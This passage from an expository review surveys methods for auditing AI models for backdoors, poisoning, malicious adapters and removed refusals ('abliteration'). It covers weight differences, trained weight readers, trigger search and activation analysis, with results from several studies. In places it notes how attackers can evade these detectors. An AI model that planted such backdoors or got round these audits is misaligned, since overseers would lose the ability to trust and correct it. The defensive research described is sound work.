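This was possible because of how Astra built the network. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are non-zero, and it uses only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. The weights into the second layer are in the hundreds, which makes each unit there either fully on or fully off. In effect, the translators decompiled a short program that Astra had compiled into weights. A Breakout network trained normally uses nearly all of its weights, and their median size is 0.08. Goworek and colleagues got equally exact translations of three other networks written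 by language models, including two that played very badly, but they don't report one for a trained network.

### Auditing small clinical networks

Trained networks can still be readable if they are small enough and the auditor knows what they are supposed to do. The radiotherapy networks of Nusrat and Nusrat were supposed to apply four rules. Claude Opus 5.5, which had both the rules and the weights, named the broken rule in 16 of the 18 flawed networks. The two it missed both had a hidden trigger.

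The researchers planted most of the flaws by letting two rules overlap in the training data. For example, if every training request that broke the rule on radiation to the jaw also broke the rule on maximum dose, a network could ignore the jaw and still get every training example right. A network that learns this shortcut has weak weights on the inputs that only the jaw rule uses. For each input, the researchers calculated the same measure of weight size as in Goedecke's heatmaps, then picked the rule whose inputs had the smallest average. This identified the ignored rule in all 20 networks with such a flaw, without using a language model.

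In three other networks, the rule for the spinal cord took effect 3 gray too late (the gray is the unit of radiation dose). The rule should apply as soon as the lowest achievable dose to the cord exceeds the permitted dose. A unit that computes this multiplies the difference between the two doses by a weight w and adds a bias b. With the study's scaling, it switches on when the difference passes −10b/w, which should be close to zero. With w = 2 and b = −0.52, for instance, it switches on at 2.6 gray. Claude worked out these switch-on points for itself, and a script that did the same calculation also found all three networks.

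The scripts had an advantage because the researchers wrote them knowing which flaws to look for, while Claude had to choose its own checks. Given only the rules, Claude guessed that the jaw rule was most likely to fail but predicted the wrong kind of failure, so its correct diagnoses depended on the weights. It also repaired every flaw it found, usually by changing about three parameters.

It had much more trouble with healthy networks. Of the five it examined, it cleared two on its own. It cleared a third only when the researchers forced it to answer, and it called that answer tentative. It wrongly reported a flaw in the fourth, and its proposed repair would have turned 2,018 correct decisions into errors. It never reached a verdict on the fifth. A safety filter interrupted several of these audits, which may have made the results worse. Healthy networks should be harder to judge in any case,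 because one badly set unit can be enough to show that a network breaks a rule, while showing that it never does requires checking how all the units work together.

Claude also sometimes found one flaw in a network and missed another. Besides the planted flaw, four early networks had an accidental one that made them pass about a quarter of the requests whose only problem was a missing anatomical structure. Claude found the planted flaw in all four networks but never found the accidental one.

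### A language model trained to read weights

Astra and Claude are general-purpose models and, as far as outsiders know, had no special training for this task. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a model for it. Their model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, examines toy transformers with about 2,000 parameters. It receives each row of a weight matrix as if it were a token, labelled with the matrix it came from, followed by a question such as whether the network has dead neurons.

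The reader's first task was to predict a toy network's output from its weights. It got stuck when it had to work through a whole feed-forward block at once, because it had learned to ignore the weight matrices and copy information from its input. It reached 99% accuracy only when it did each matrix multiplication separately and ordinary code handled the steps in between.

To detect backdoors, Kabra and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about networks, using about 4,400 networks with harmless quirks and no backdoors. They tested it on 50 clean networks and 50 with backdoors, combining its answers to 13 questions into a suspicion score for each network. On the simplest kind of backdoor, the method flagged 94% of the backdoored networks and 20% of the clean ones.

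The next table compares it with two simple statistics on four kinds of backdoor. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Backdoor | Overall size of the weights | Statistic on the attention matrices | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the first position | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
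| The same, trained to look normal on the statistics | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger in the last position | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Much weaker backdoor | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The attention statistic is slightly better than the reader when the backdoor has to carry information from the first position to the last, because the attention matrices move that information. It is useless when the trigger is already in the last position. The reader is more consistent, which helps an auditor who doesn't know what kind of attack to expect.

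Kabra and colleagues say that the reader detects statistical signs that accompany backdoors, and one of their comparisons supports this. A reader trained from scratch detected backdoors better than one that started from the version that had learned to simulate networks, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.73. False alarms would also be a problem in practice. If 10 of 1,000 downloaded models had backdoors, a detector with these rates would flag about nine of them along with 198 clean models. The method also gives the reader every row of every matrix, which becomes impractical beyond a few million parameters, and even the smallest Gemma 3 has far more than that.

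### Poisoned language models

Goworek and colleagues tried the task on real, though small, language models. They trained 190-million-parameter versions of Olmo 3 and saved the weights of a clean one and a poisoned one as plain text in a folder. Astra could open and write files but not run code. It was told that one of the two models was poisoned and had to identify which.

The poison made the model write gibberish whenever a particular keyword appeared. When the team mixed the poisoned examples into the whole of training, Astra picked the right model in 10 of 10 attempts. When they instead added the poison by training the clean model a little further, Astra was right in 7 of 10. Tossing a coin would give at least seven right answers about 17% of the time, so the second result is weak evidence of any ability. Astra never found the keyword or described what the poisoned model did.

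Astra's explanations show that in the first case it had noticed a difference in some of the vocabulary's reserved tokens, which almost never occur in ordinary text. The embeddings of several of these tokens still looked like random starting values in the clean model but had clearly been trained in the poisoned one. Astra concluded that these tokens were the trigger. But the traces probably came from the attack's gibberish output rather than the trigger, because the attackers had drawn that gibberish at random from the whole vocabulary, including reserved tokens. An attack that made the model write ordinary words might have left no such traces.

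For the model poisoned afterwards, Astra mostly pointed to the output weights of the end-of-text token and concluded, also incorrectly, that somebody had trained the model to stop early. Both clues came from the embedding and unembedding matrices, which are the easiest parts of a language model to interpret because each row belongs to a known token.

The layers in between have no such labels. Even if researchers could list every feature a model represents, those features would still have to share a smaller number of dimensions between layers. According to an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, this sharing makes the effective weights between features overlap, so two features can look connected even when the model doesn't use the connection.

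One of the MIT experiments shows that the middle layers are still partly readable. Takehi and colleagues removed the input and output layers from three small language models, and Astra, using Python, named the language of the training text in all six attempts, though with only 48% to 62% confidence in a choice of three. It also identified each model's copying heads, the attention heads that repeat earlier text, and its answers matched the measured ones exactly. Astra found them by multiplying weight matrices, a method that Elhage and colleagues had published in 2021. Copying heads have a known signature that an auditor can calculate, but nobody has a similar formula for detecting a model that lies.

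Goworek and colleagues also tested that case, using four LoRA adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Two gave the model a harmless personality: one explained everything as if to a child, and the other was gloomy and reluctant. The other two were malicious, making the model either a constant liar or a scammer. Astra received the base model and one adapter of each kind, and it identified the malicious one in 23 of 32 attempts. Guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time, but all the attempts used the same four adapters, so Astra may have picked up on some accidental difference between them. It tended to comment on which layers had changed most and never worked out what the malicious adapters made the model do.

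In the last test, the malicious adapter inserted harmful links or refused all requests, but only when a keyword appeared. Astra identified the adapter in 13 of 32 attempts at one reasoning setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one, which is what guessing would produce. It didn't find the keyword or the behaviour in any of the 64 attempts. Goworek and colleagues note that Bulut had reported more success on comparable tasks, but with much smaller networks or with an auditor that could use Python to analyse the weights.

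## What does the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version show?

An auditor who has both a fine-tuned model and its base model can subtract the weights of one from the other, matrix by matrix:

ΔW = W(update) − W(base)

Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's removes what the two have in common and leaves ΔW, the effect of the fine-tuning. This makes the problem much smaller, because the base model's weights are the product of its whole training, while ΔW reflects only the fine-tuning examples, which numbered between 900 and 5,400 per model in Bulut's main experiment. The hidden units of the two models are also already aligned. A LoRA adapter doesn't require the subtraction, because its file already contains the matrices B and A, whose product is ΔW apart from a scaling factor.

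ΔW is still hard to interpret. Bulut's full fine-tunes changed 100 million weights, mostly for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. An auditor needs a way to summarise those changes and describe them in words, and needs to know what an ordinary fine-tune looks like.

### From a matrix to a list of words

Each layer of a transformer adds to the residual stream through two matrices, one at the end of its attention part and one at the end of its MLP. In the MLP's matrix, each column of ΔW is the change in what one hidden unit writes. Auditors often summarise such a matrix with singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits it into simple pieces and sorts them by size:

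ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern of activity across the hidden units, and each u is a direction in the residual stream. When the hidden units' activity matches v₁, the update adds a vector along u₁, scaled by σ₁.

Suppose the residual stream has three numbers and the MLP has two hidden units. Fine-tuning has changed what unit 1 writes by (3, 4, 0) and what unit 2 writes by (0, 0, 1). Then u₁ is (0.6, 0.8, 0) with a strength of 5, and u₂ is (0, 0, 1) with a strength of 1. The piece with u₁ accounts for 25/26, or 96%, of the squared size of the change, so an auditor who keeps only that piece discards about 4% of it.

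To interpret a direction such as u₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the auditor can score it the way the model scores its final vector, by taking the dot product with each token's row in the unembedding matrix. If the row for "invalid" were (3, 4, 1), the row for "return" (4, −3, 0) and the row for "test" (−1, 0, 3), the scores would be 5, 0 and −0.6. The auditor would learn that the fine-tune has changed how the model writes "invalid". Researchers call this projection the logit lens when they apply it to a model's internal state at an intermediate layer.

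SVD does not determine the signs of the singular vectors u and v, because reversing both gives the same product. A token that stands out may therefore have become either more or less likely. The logit lens also maps a direction from an early layer directly to tokens, skipping the later layers, which can rotate it, amplify it or mix it with other directions.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested a correction to the logit lens called the J++-lens, which uses one matrix per layer to estimate what the later layers do to a direction on average. They trained backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B and checked how high a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked among 72,558 tokens. One backdoor made the model bring up whales. The highest-ranked whale-related word was 28th with the logit lens and first with the J++-lens, ahead of "the", "for" and several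 fragments. The J++-lens put a word naming the hidden behaviour in the top ten for 11 of the 12 backdoored models.

The researchers knew which words to look for, but an auditor would have to spot them in the list. The backdoor examples also made up 20% to 50% of the training data. If an attacker hid a few poisoned examples in a large, legitimate fine-tuning dataset, the strongest directions would probably reflect the legitimate examples.

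For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. None of the methods ranked the whale words high for the controls. The result was less clear for an adapter that made the model comply with harmful requests. Refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal" stood out, but they stood out just as much in the control, which had learned to refuse the same requests. The weights showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

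### One row, from the weights to the verdict

Bulut's method turns ΔW into a one-page summary for a language model to read. For half of the page, a script uses SVD to find the 16 strongest directions of change in each matrix that writes to the residual stream, then looks for tokens that stand out along them. In three trial models, these directions held only 15% to 19% of the squared size of the change in a typical layer's MLP matrix. They revealed both "test", the old ending of the web address, and "invalid", the new one, in only 10 of the 17 backdoored models that Bulut used to develop the page.

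The other half of the page therefore uses the whole change, but only in the last layer's MLP. No later layer can alter this MLP's output, so the script can score that output directly against the vocabulary. It does this for 115 tokens that occur in the correct answers to six example tasks.

One of them is "test", which ends every web address in those tasks. The script feeds the embedding of "test" through the base model's last MLP, then through the update's, and subtracts one output from the other. It scores the difference against the whole vocabulary and expresses each score in standard deviations from the average. On the page that Bulut reproduces, "invalid" scored highest at 9.0, followed by four versions of the same word with capitals or a leading space, at 6.8, 6.6, 6.3 and 4.6. For a random direction, the highest score would be about 4.7.

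The embedding of "test" is only a stand-in for the model's internal state, which also depends on the rest of the text. Gemma 3 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so its internal state resembles the embedding of "test" when it has just processed that token or is about to output it. The second case is consistent with a redirect, in which the update pushes the model towards "invalid" where it was going to output "test".

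The script then checks the row against 22 clean fine-tunes that Bulut made from the same base model. None of them had "invalid" among the five tokens they raised most at "test". Compared with these references, the score for "invalid" was 9.9 standard deviations above normal. That score isn't decisive, because clean fine-tunes have odd rows too, and the oddest row in each reference scored between 5.8 and 14.2. On the same page, a comma raised "<=" and "++)" with a score of 6.5. The backdoor was recognisable because a new ending appeared exactly where a web address ends, not because of the size of the score.

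GPT-6 Astra received the 80-row page, the six tasks and a short brief. According to the brief, the update should make the model better at writing code for web requests without changing where requests go. Astra could not run the model or use any tools. It cited the "test" row and three others, and answered that the update replaces ".test" with ".invalid" in web addresses, which the brief does not cover. It gave a 93% probability that the update did something security-relevant outside the brief, and Bulut counted anything above 50% as a flag. When the brief allowed this redirect, Astra reported the same change but put the probability at 5%.

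The page can show only what the backdoor does, not what triggers it, because the script works from single tokens and its input never includes the trigger phrase.

### What the method caught and missed

Bulut set the prompt, the threshold and the criteria for success before training the test models. Astra had to flag at least 75% of the models with the main backdoor and at most 9 of 320 clean ones. Bulut also planned to delete the rows that showed the redirect and, separately, the same number of other rows. Deleting the redirect rows had to lower the share of models flagged by at least 50 percentage points. The results met all three criteria.

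| What Astra reviewed | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Main backdoor (redirect to .invalid) | 40 of 47 |
| Clean models | 7 of 320 |
| Main backdoor, telling rows deleted | 0 of 47 |
| Main backdoor, other rows deleted | 41 of 47 |
| Main backdoor, with a brief that allows it | 1 of 47 |
| Redirect to .localhost, a new destination | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another address | 6 of 15 |
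| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 |
| Harmful changes proposed by another language model | 2 of 16 |
| Main backdoor in LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 |

Astra flagged 40 of the 47 models with the main backdoor and described the redirect correctly in all 40. Poisoned examples made up 4%, 11% or 22% of the training data. Astra caught 11 of 16 models at 4% and 29 of 31 at the two higher rates. Six of the seven pages it missed listed "invalid", mostly in only one or two rows.

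When Astra raised a false alarm on a clean model, it had usually mistaken an unrelated word such as "root" or "list" for a change to part of an address. None of these false alarms involved "invalid". Astra's false positive rate was 2.2%, so the number of false alarms will depend on how many of the models under review are clean.

Another 640 clean models were trained on .invalid addresses as often as the backdoored ones, but only in tasks that asked for them. Astra flagged five of these models. The test was meant to show that Astra could distinguish a hidden rule from a word that was merely in the training data, but the word almost never appeared. The base model already wrote .invalid addresses when a task asked for them, so fine-tuning taught these models nothing new.

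The method did much worse on changes that Bulut had not designed it for. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which had no information about how the review worked, proposed the two harmful changes in the table's second-to-last row. In the first, the model's code contained an error check that no longer checked anything, and Astra flagged none of the 8 models with this change. In the second, the code appended a callback address to each web address, and Astra flagged 2 of 8. Bulut thinks the method finds rules that replace a whole token at a position the page examines.

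The failure on adapters has a more mechanical cause. These adapters changed only the attention matrices, so the last MLP was identical in both models and half of the page was empty. The other half, which showed the SVD results, listed a form of "invalid" for 7 of the 48 adapters, but Astra didn't flag any of them.

Bulut also repeated a small part of the experiment on Gemma 3 1B, which is about four times as large. Astra flagged all 9 backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones, and the row that indicated the backdoor stood out about twice as much as in the smaller model.

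### A short script and twelve runs

Once the page shows that the update raises "invalid" at "test", an auditor may not need a language model to read it. Bulut wrote a script that looks for a new word at any token in a web address. It flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, the same number as Astra, but also 26 of the 320 clean ones. Bulut then compared the two on a wider set of reviews with different briefs, using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on cases that should be flagged and cases that shouldn't. Astra scored 92.8% and the script 88.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

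Detection therefore depends mostly on how the page is designed. Astra has some practical advantages over the script, such as reading a brief in plain English. It also worked on the 1B model without adjustment, while the script, with its old threshold, wrongly flagged 17 of the 27 clean models there. A weaker model can still miss backdoors when given a well-designed page. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model flagged none of the 47 backdoored models, whereas Gemini 4 Argon flagged 42.

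Bulut then tried a comparison that runs the models but needs little compute. The base model and the update each process the six example tasks with their correct answers, which takes twelve runs in total. A script lists the tokens that the update makes at least twice as likely as the base model does, and Astra reads the list.

| | Flagged from the weights | Flagged from the twelve runs |
|---|---|---|
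| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Backdoored adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

None of the tasks contained the trigger, but the comparison still worked because the backdoor also changed the model's behaviour without it. The updated model still wrote the correct address almost every time, but it gave "invalid" a higher probability than the base model did. The difference on full fine-tunes could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but the difference on adapters is far too large to be.

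Petrowitsch and colleagues also found that comparing outputs did as well as any other method on ordinary backdoors. Attackers can hide a backdoor from either output comparisons or weight comparisons, but no single trick the team tried worked against both, so the team recommends that auditors use both.

### Judging a pair and judging one model

Before the main experiment, Bulut ran a pilot in which a leading language model had the full weights and could write code to analyse them. Given pairs of Gemma 3 270M fine-tunes, one backdoored and one clean, it picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs, a result with a 1 in 131,072 chance under random guessing. When it judged the models one at a time, it flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored models and none of 21 clean ones.

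An auditor with a pair of models knows that one is bad and only has to decide which looks worse. With a single model, the auditor has to decide how strange it must look to count as bad. In the pilot, the language model acting as auditor often found the changed output but would not call it a backdoor unless it also found the trigger. Some of the gap between the two settings therefore came from its standard of proof rather than from missing the change.

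Auditors rarely have a clean but otherwise identical copy of the model they are checking. In the main experiment, the reference fine-tunes partly substituted for one, and the brief told Astra which changes to expect. The prompt also told Astra not to guess at a trigger, so Astra no longer had reason to withhold an answer because it lacked one.

Having both the base model and its fine-tuned version doesn't guarantee that an audit will succeed. In the MIT experiments, Astra failed to pick the sycophantic copy of Gemma. One likely reason is that flattery can use almost any words, so no single token has to stand out, whereas a redirect swaps one specific token for another.

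### Classifiers trained on known backdoors

An older approach trains a classifier to separate clean models from backdoored ones, without describing the difference in words. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used one of the simplest possible classifiers, which multiplies each weight by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and flags the model if the total is high enough. One of several refinements was to subtract the weights of a reference model first. The method did well in public competitions on image, language and game-playing models, including competitions run by TrojAI, a US government research programme on hidden behaviour in AI models.

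Classifiers like this need many labelled models that resemble the one under review. If those models don't share a common starting point, their units may also be in different orders. Sorting the weights in each matrix by size makes the models easier to compare but discards each weight's original position, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). Huster and colleagues also warned that a model with much more capacity than its task needs may show few signs of poisoning in its weights. Large language models could well fit that description.

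Classifiers have detected backdoors in LoRA adapters from their weights, which Bulut's page failed to do. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation of clean and backdoored adapters on held-out benchmarks for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports the same result on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, using simple measures of the size of BA for each of the 196 matrices that the adapter changes.

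However, a perfect score on one set of adapters may not carry over to others. The size of the weight difference ΔW also depends on ordinary choices such as the learning rate. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a detector based on weight differences that wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the differences to a common size removed both false alarms. The same paper cites a weights-only detector that separated adapters perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but had an AUROC of only 0.65 at 7 billion.

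### Comparing with known kinds of training

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, a method that gives a score instead of a yes or no. The researchers fine-tuned reference models on three kinds of data: answers that comply with harmful requests, refusals of such requests, and ordinary tasks. They averaged the weight changes of the models trained on compliant answers to get a harmful reference, and combined those from the other two kinds of data into a harmless one. To score an unknown update, TRACE finds the mixture of the two references that is closest to its ΔW. If that mixture is 0.3 times the harmful reference plus 0.6 times the harmless one, the score is the harmful share, 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6), or 0.33.

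On four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the TRACE score had a near-perfect rank correlation with the share of harmful examples in the training data (0.986 to 0.992). It also distinguished models that had learned to comply with harmful prompts from models that had learned to refuse the same prompts, with an AUROC of 0.988. This is strong evidence that the score reflects the behaviour that training rewards, not just the subject of the prompts.

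The method did badly on backdoors with a trigger. Its AUROC was 0.232, well below the 0.5 of random guessing, so the backdoored models tended to look less harmful than the clean ones. Adding reference models with the same kind of backdoor raised the AUROC to 0.721, but an auditor who doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect wouldn't have those references.

Some changes have a recognisable shape of their own. "Abliteration" is a popular way to remove a model's refusals by editing its weights so that they can no longer write along an internal direction linked to refusing. Because the edit targets one direction, ΔW consists almost entirely of one SVD piece. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, measures this as the largest squared strength divided by the sum of them all:

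σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

The small example with strengths of 5 and 1 would score 0.96. Hurtado averaged this measure over the middle layers of each of 57 public models without refusals and 37 harmless fine-tunes and merged models. The average separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.90. Adding a measure of how much a model's activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts raised the AUROC to 0.95, but required running the model.

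The weight measure responds to any edit concentrated in one direction, including one that strengthens refusals. The harmless group contained no models with such edits, so Hurtado considers the measured false positive rate an underestimate.

The audit also depends on having the right base model. When Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 chat model with the version from before its chat training, the measure fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still enough to detect the edit. But if the supposed base model has lost its refusals too, subtraction removes the evidence of the edit. Hurtado therefore argues that the original publisher should vouch for the base model, rather than whoever uploaded the modified version.

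### Looking for the trigger

Bulut's page shows what a backdoor does but not what sets it off. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a method that does the reverse. It examines the matrices that read from the residual stream in the early layers, on the theory that a model that has learned to watch for a phrase must react to it differently from the start. For each token k, the method takes the token's typical internal state x_k from the base model and measures how strongly the weight change acts on it:

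score(k) = average length of ΔW·x_k over the matrices examined

These scores are almost useless by themselves. Scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model correlated at 0.78, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the training data. The method therefore subtracts a clean fine-tune instead of the base model, and compares each token's score with its usual range among pairs of clean fine-tunes. For example, if "the" scores 50 but normally averages 49 with a standard deviation of 5, its adjusted score is 0.2 standard deviations above average. If "ledger" scores 20 but normally averages 8 with a standard deviation of 2, its adjusted score is 6, which makes it the suspicious token. In one test, the adjusted scores identified the trigger in all three models, while the raw scores identified it in none.

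The backdoored models answered questions correctly unless the prompt began with a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", which made them agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. For that trigger, the method's top candidate out of 49,152 tokens was "ledger". The method identified part of the correct phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The training data also contained decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but had honest answers, so detecting that some prefix was special would not have been enough to identify the trigger.

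Petrowitsch and colleagues obtained a less reassuring result with a similar search on Qwen3.5-4B. A trigger word ranked first or second for four of their six backdoored models, but it also ranked high for the matching controls, which had seen the trigger in training without learning to misbehave. The search found words the model had learned to recognise, whether or not they triggered misbehaviour. An auditor can find out which candidates are triggers by adding each one to ordinary prompts and seeing whether the answers change.

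The backdoor may not depend on the trace in the weights. When every weight examined for the 14-of-14 result was restored to its original value, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. The detection method has succeeded only on models with at most half a billion parameters, and an attacker who knows how it works can evade it.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) avoids the search for a trigger by monitoring the model in use. It takes the strongest SVD directions of ΔW and flags any text that produces unusually high or low activity along one of them. The same directions can show what a company trained its model for. In popular chat models, they pointed to equation solving, marketing strategies and, unexpectedly, prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The developers of one of these models, OLMo, had published its fine-tuning data, so Zhong and Raghunathan could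 trace several of the findings to a specific set of conversations in it.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained a model to report what fine-tuning had done to it, a method they call Diff Interpretation Tuning. They fine-tuned 4,760 versions of a model, each to bring up a particular topic only after a secret three-digit code. They used 4,660 of these versions to train a single LoRA adapter. With this adapter added, any of the versions was supposed to name its hidden topic when asked "What topic were you trained on?"

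For the 100 versions held back for testing, a language model graded the answers on a five-point scale. For Qwen3-4B, the adapter scored an average of 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the same question without it and 1.38 for asking 20 varied questions. The adapter was almost as good when the trigger was an invisible character, a type of trigger absent from its training. The method runs the model, so it isn't static analysis, but it needs neither the trigger nor a list of suspicious words.

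The adapter does need to be trained on the kind of change it will describe. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to summarise news stories that a model had learned, and it scored 4.22 on that task. On hidden topics it scored 1.22, no better than asking the question without an adapter. The adapter trained on hidden topics did equally badly on news stories.

Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the three-digit code instead of the topic. It failed on all 100 test versions of each of the five models they tried. They suggest that finding a trigger may be inherently harder, because a model can recognise the right code without storing it in a form that can be read back. The 14 successes on "Quartz ledger:" and similar phrases show that some triggers can be read from the weights. But those triggers contained distinctive words, and the method that found them ignores digits,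 so it could not have found the three-digit codes either.

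## What do a model's internal activations add?

When Gemma 3 270M processes a text of 1,000 tokens, its 18 layers produce 18,000 residual stream vectors, one for each layer at each position. These vectors can contain information that never appears in the output, such as a guess about who the user is. But they are unlabelled, so an auditor has to turn them into words or measurements, then check whether the result is right.

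### Comparing two models on unrelated text

An auditor who has the base model can subtract activations instead of weights. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. They recorded the middle layer's output at each of the first five tokens and averaged the difference at each position j:

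δ_j = average over all texts of (h_j of the fine-tuned model − h_j of the base model)

δ indicated the subject of the training data, even though the web text was unrelated to the fine-tuning and the differences might have averaged out to noise.

The researchers turned δ into words with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into the model's activations at the end of a prompt. The prompt lists a few words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again. If the model continues the pattern, it outputs a word for whatever the vector represents. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

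They also added δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered 20 unrelated prompts. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on false facts about baking produced a heading for a cake recipe. Another model was fine-tuned only on number sequences, generated in a way that passes on a preference for cats without mentioning them. With δ added, its joke was about "a cozy cat coffee".

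The full test covered 33 fine-tuned models, made from seven starting models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six played a game in which they hinted at a secret word, and the last was the cat model. An agent based on GPT-5 received the word lists and the altered answers, and in one version could also send five prompts to both models. Black-box agents got ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts and could send up to 50 more. A language model graded each agent's description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had identified the broad subject, and higher grades required details.

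| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% of models | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Outputs only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The method doesn't need the exact starting model. In a test on models trained on false facts, the agent did about as well when the researchers instead subtracted the activations of the version from before chat training.

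Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time, even at the start of a text about something else. They tested this by mixing ordinary web text into 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Adding 4,000 ordinary samples weakened the traces considerably, and with 40,000, none of the agents averaged a grade above 2. The added text also made one of the three models, Llama 3.2 1B, learn the false facts less well, but it affected the other two much less. Ordinary chat fine-tuning, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces.

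The 91% therefore applies to models with a very uniform fine-tuning set. As with weight differences, a few poisoned examples in a large and varied dataset would probably be much harder to detect. The result also complicates research on auditing, because researchers often plant behaviours with this kind of narrow training. A method that does well on their test models may be detecting the effects of narrow training rather than the planted behaviour.

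### Measuring one concept with a steering vector

The vector δ compares two models on the same text. A steering vector compares two sets of texts in the same model, and the usual way to calculate it is a difference of means:

v = (1/n) Σ h(x_i) − (1/m) Σ h(y_i)

Here the x_i are n texts that express a concept, the y_i are m texts that express its opposite, and h is the activation at a chosen layer. Adding a multiple of v to the activations as the model runs pushes the model towards the concept. The method assumes that the model represents the concept as a direction, and the auditor has to search for the layer where the vector works best.

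Suppose each activation has only two numbers. If activations average (3, 1) for texts about women and (1, 1) for texts about men, the difference v is (2, 0). But if the texts about women also mention nursing more often, v will partly reflect nursing, and the auditor may mistake an effect of occupation for an effect of gender.

In their audits for bias, Cyberey and colleagues use a version of this vector designed to better isolate the concept. They use the model's output probabilities to measure how strongly each text suggests one gender over the other, and give the strongest texts the most weight. They also subtract the average activation of neutral texts. To test a credit-scoring model, they remove explicit mentions of gender from the loan applications, then set gender in the model's activations. They first remove whatever each application has along the vector's direction, then add the vector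 at strengths from −1 to 1. In the two-number example, an application at (1.5, 4) would move to (0, 4), then to somewhere between (−2, 4) and (2, 4), while the second number, which might represent income, stays the same.

The model fails the audit if its predictions then change more than negligibly. This method found bias that changes to the text had missed, partly because a model can infer gender from details such as an occupation, and swapping "he" for "she" leaves those details unchanged. The texts used to build the steering vector contain both explicit and implicit signs of gender.

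That breadth makes the result harder to interpret, since some of the measured effect may come from the associated traits and occupations. Steering can also put a model into internal states that no real application would produce. To address this, Cyberey and colleagues ran a second black-box test that changed the applications' text in a different way. It revealed bias in the outputs that the standard test had missed because it had not changed the right words. They also report that steering had little effect on other variables relevant to the decisions.

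### Listing features with a sparse autoencoder

Steering vectors are useful to an auditor who already suspects something. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that researchers developed to separate features in superposition, produces a list of candidate concepts without anyone naming them first. It takes an activation x, calculates a strength for each feature in a long list, and rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

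f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts E, D, b and c over many activations to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which leads the autoencoder to use only a few at a time. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The columns of D need a fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty just by making them longer.

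The earlier example of superposition had three features in two dimensions: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). B alone rebuilds the activation (−0.5, 0.87) exactly. A, B and C add up to zero, so A + 2B + C also rebuilds it exactly. The total strength is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the penalty favours using B alone.

The output is a list of numbered features with their strengths. To find out what a feature means, a person or a language model looks at the texts that activate it most and proposes a name, which may be too broad or wrong.

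A sparse autoencoder can also miss much of what the model uses. In a forum post, Bushnaq (*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, 2024) estimated how much a model's predictions worsen when its activations at one layer are replaced with the versions rebuilt by the best autoencoders of the time. The predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. If a concept is missing from the autoencoder's list of features, the auditor therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it.

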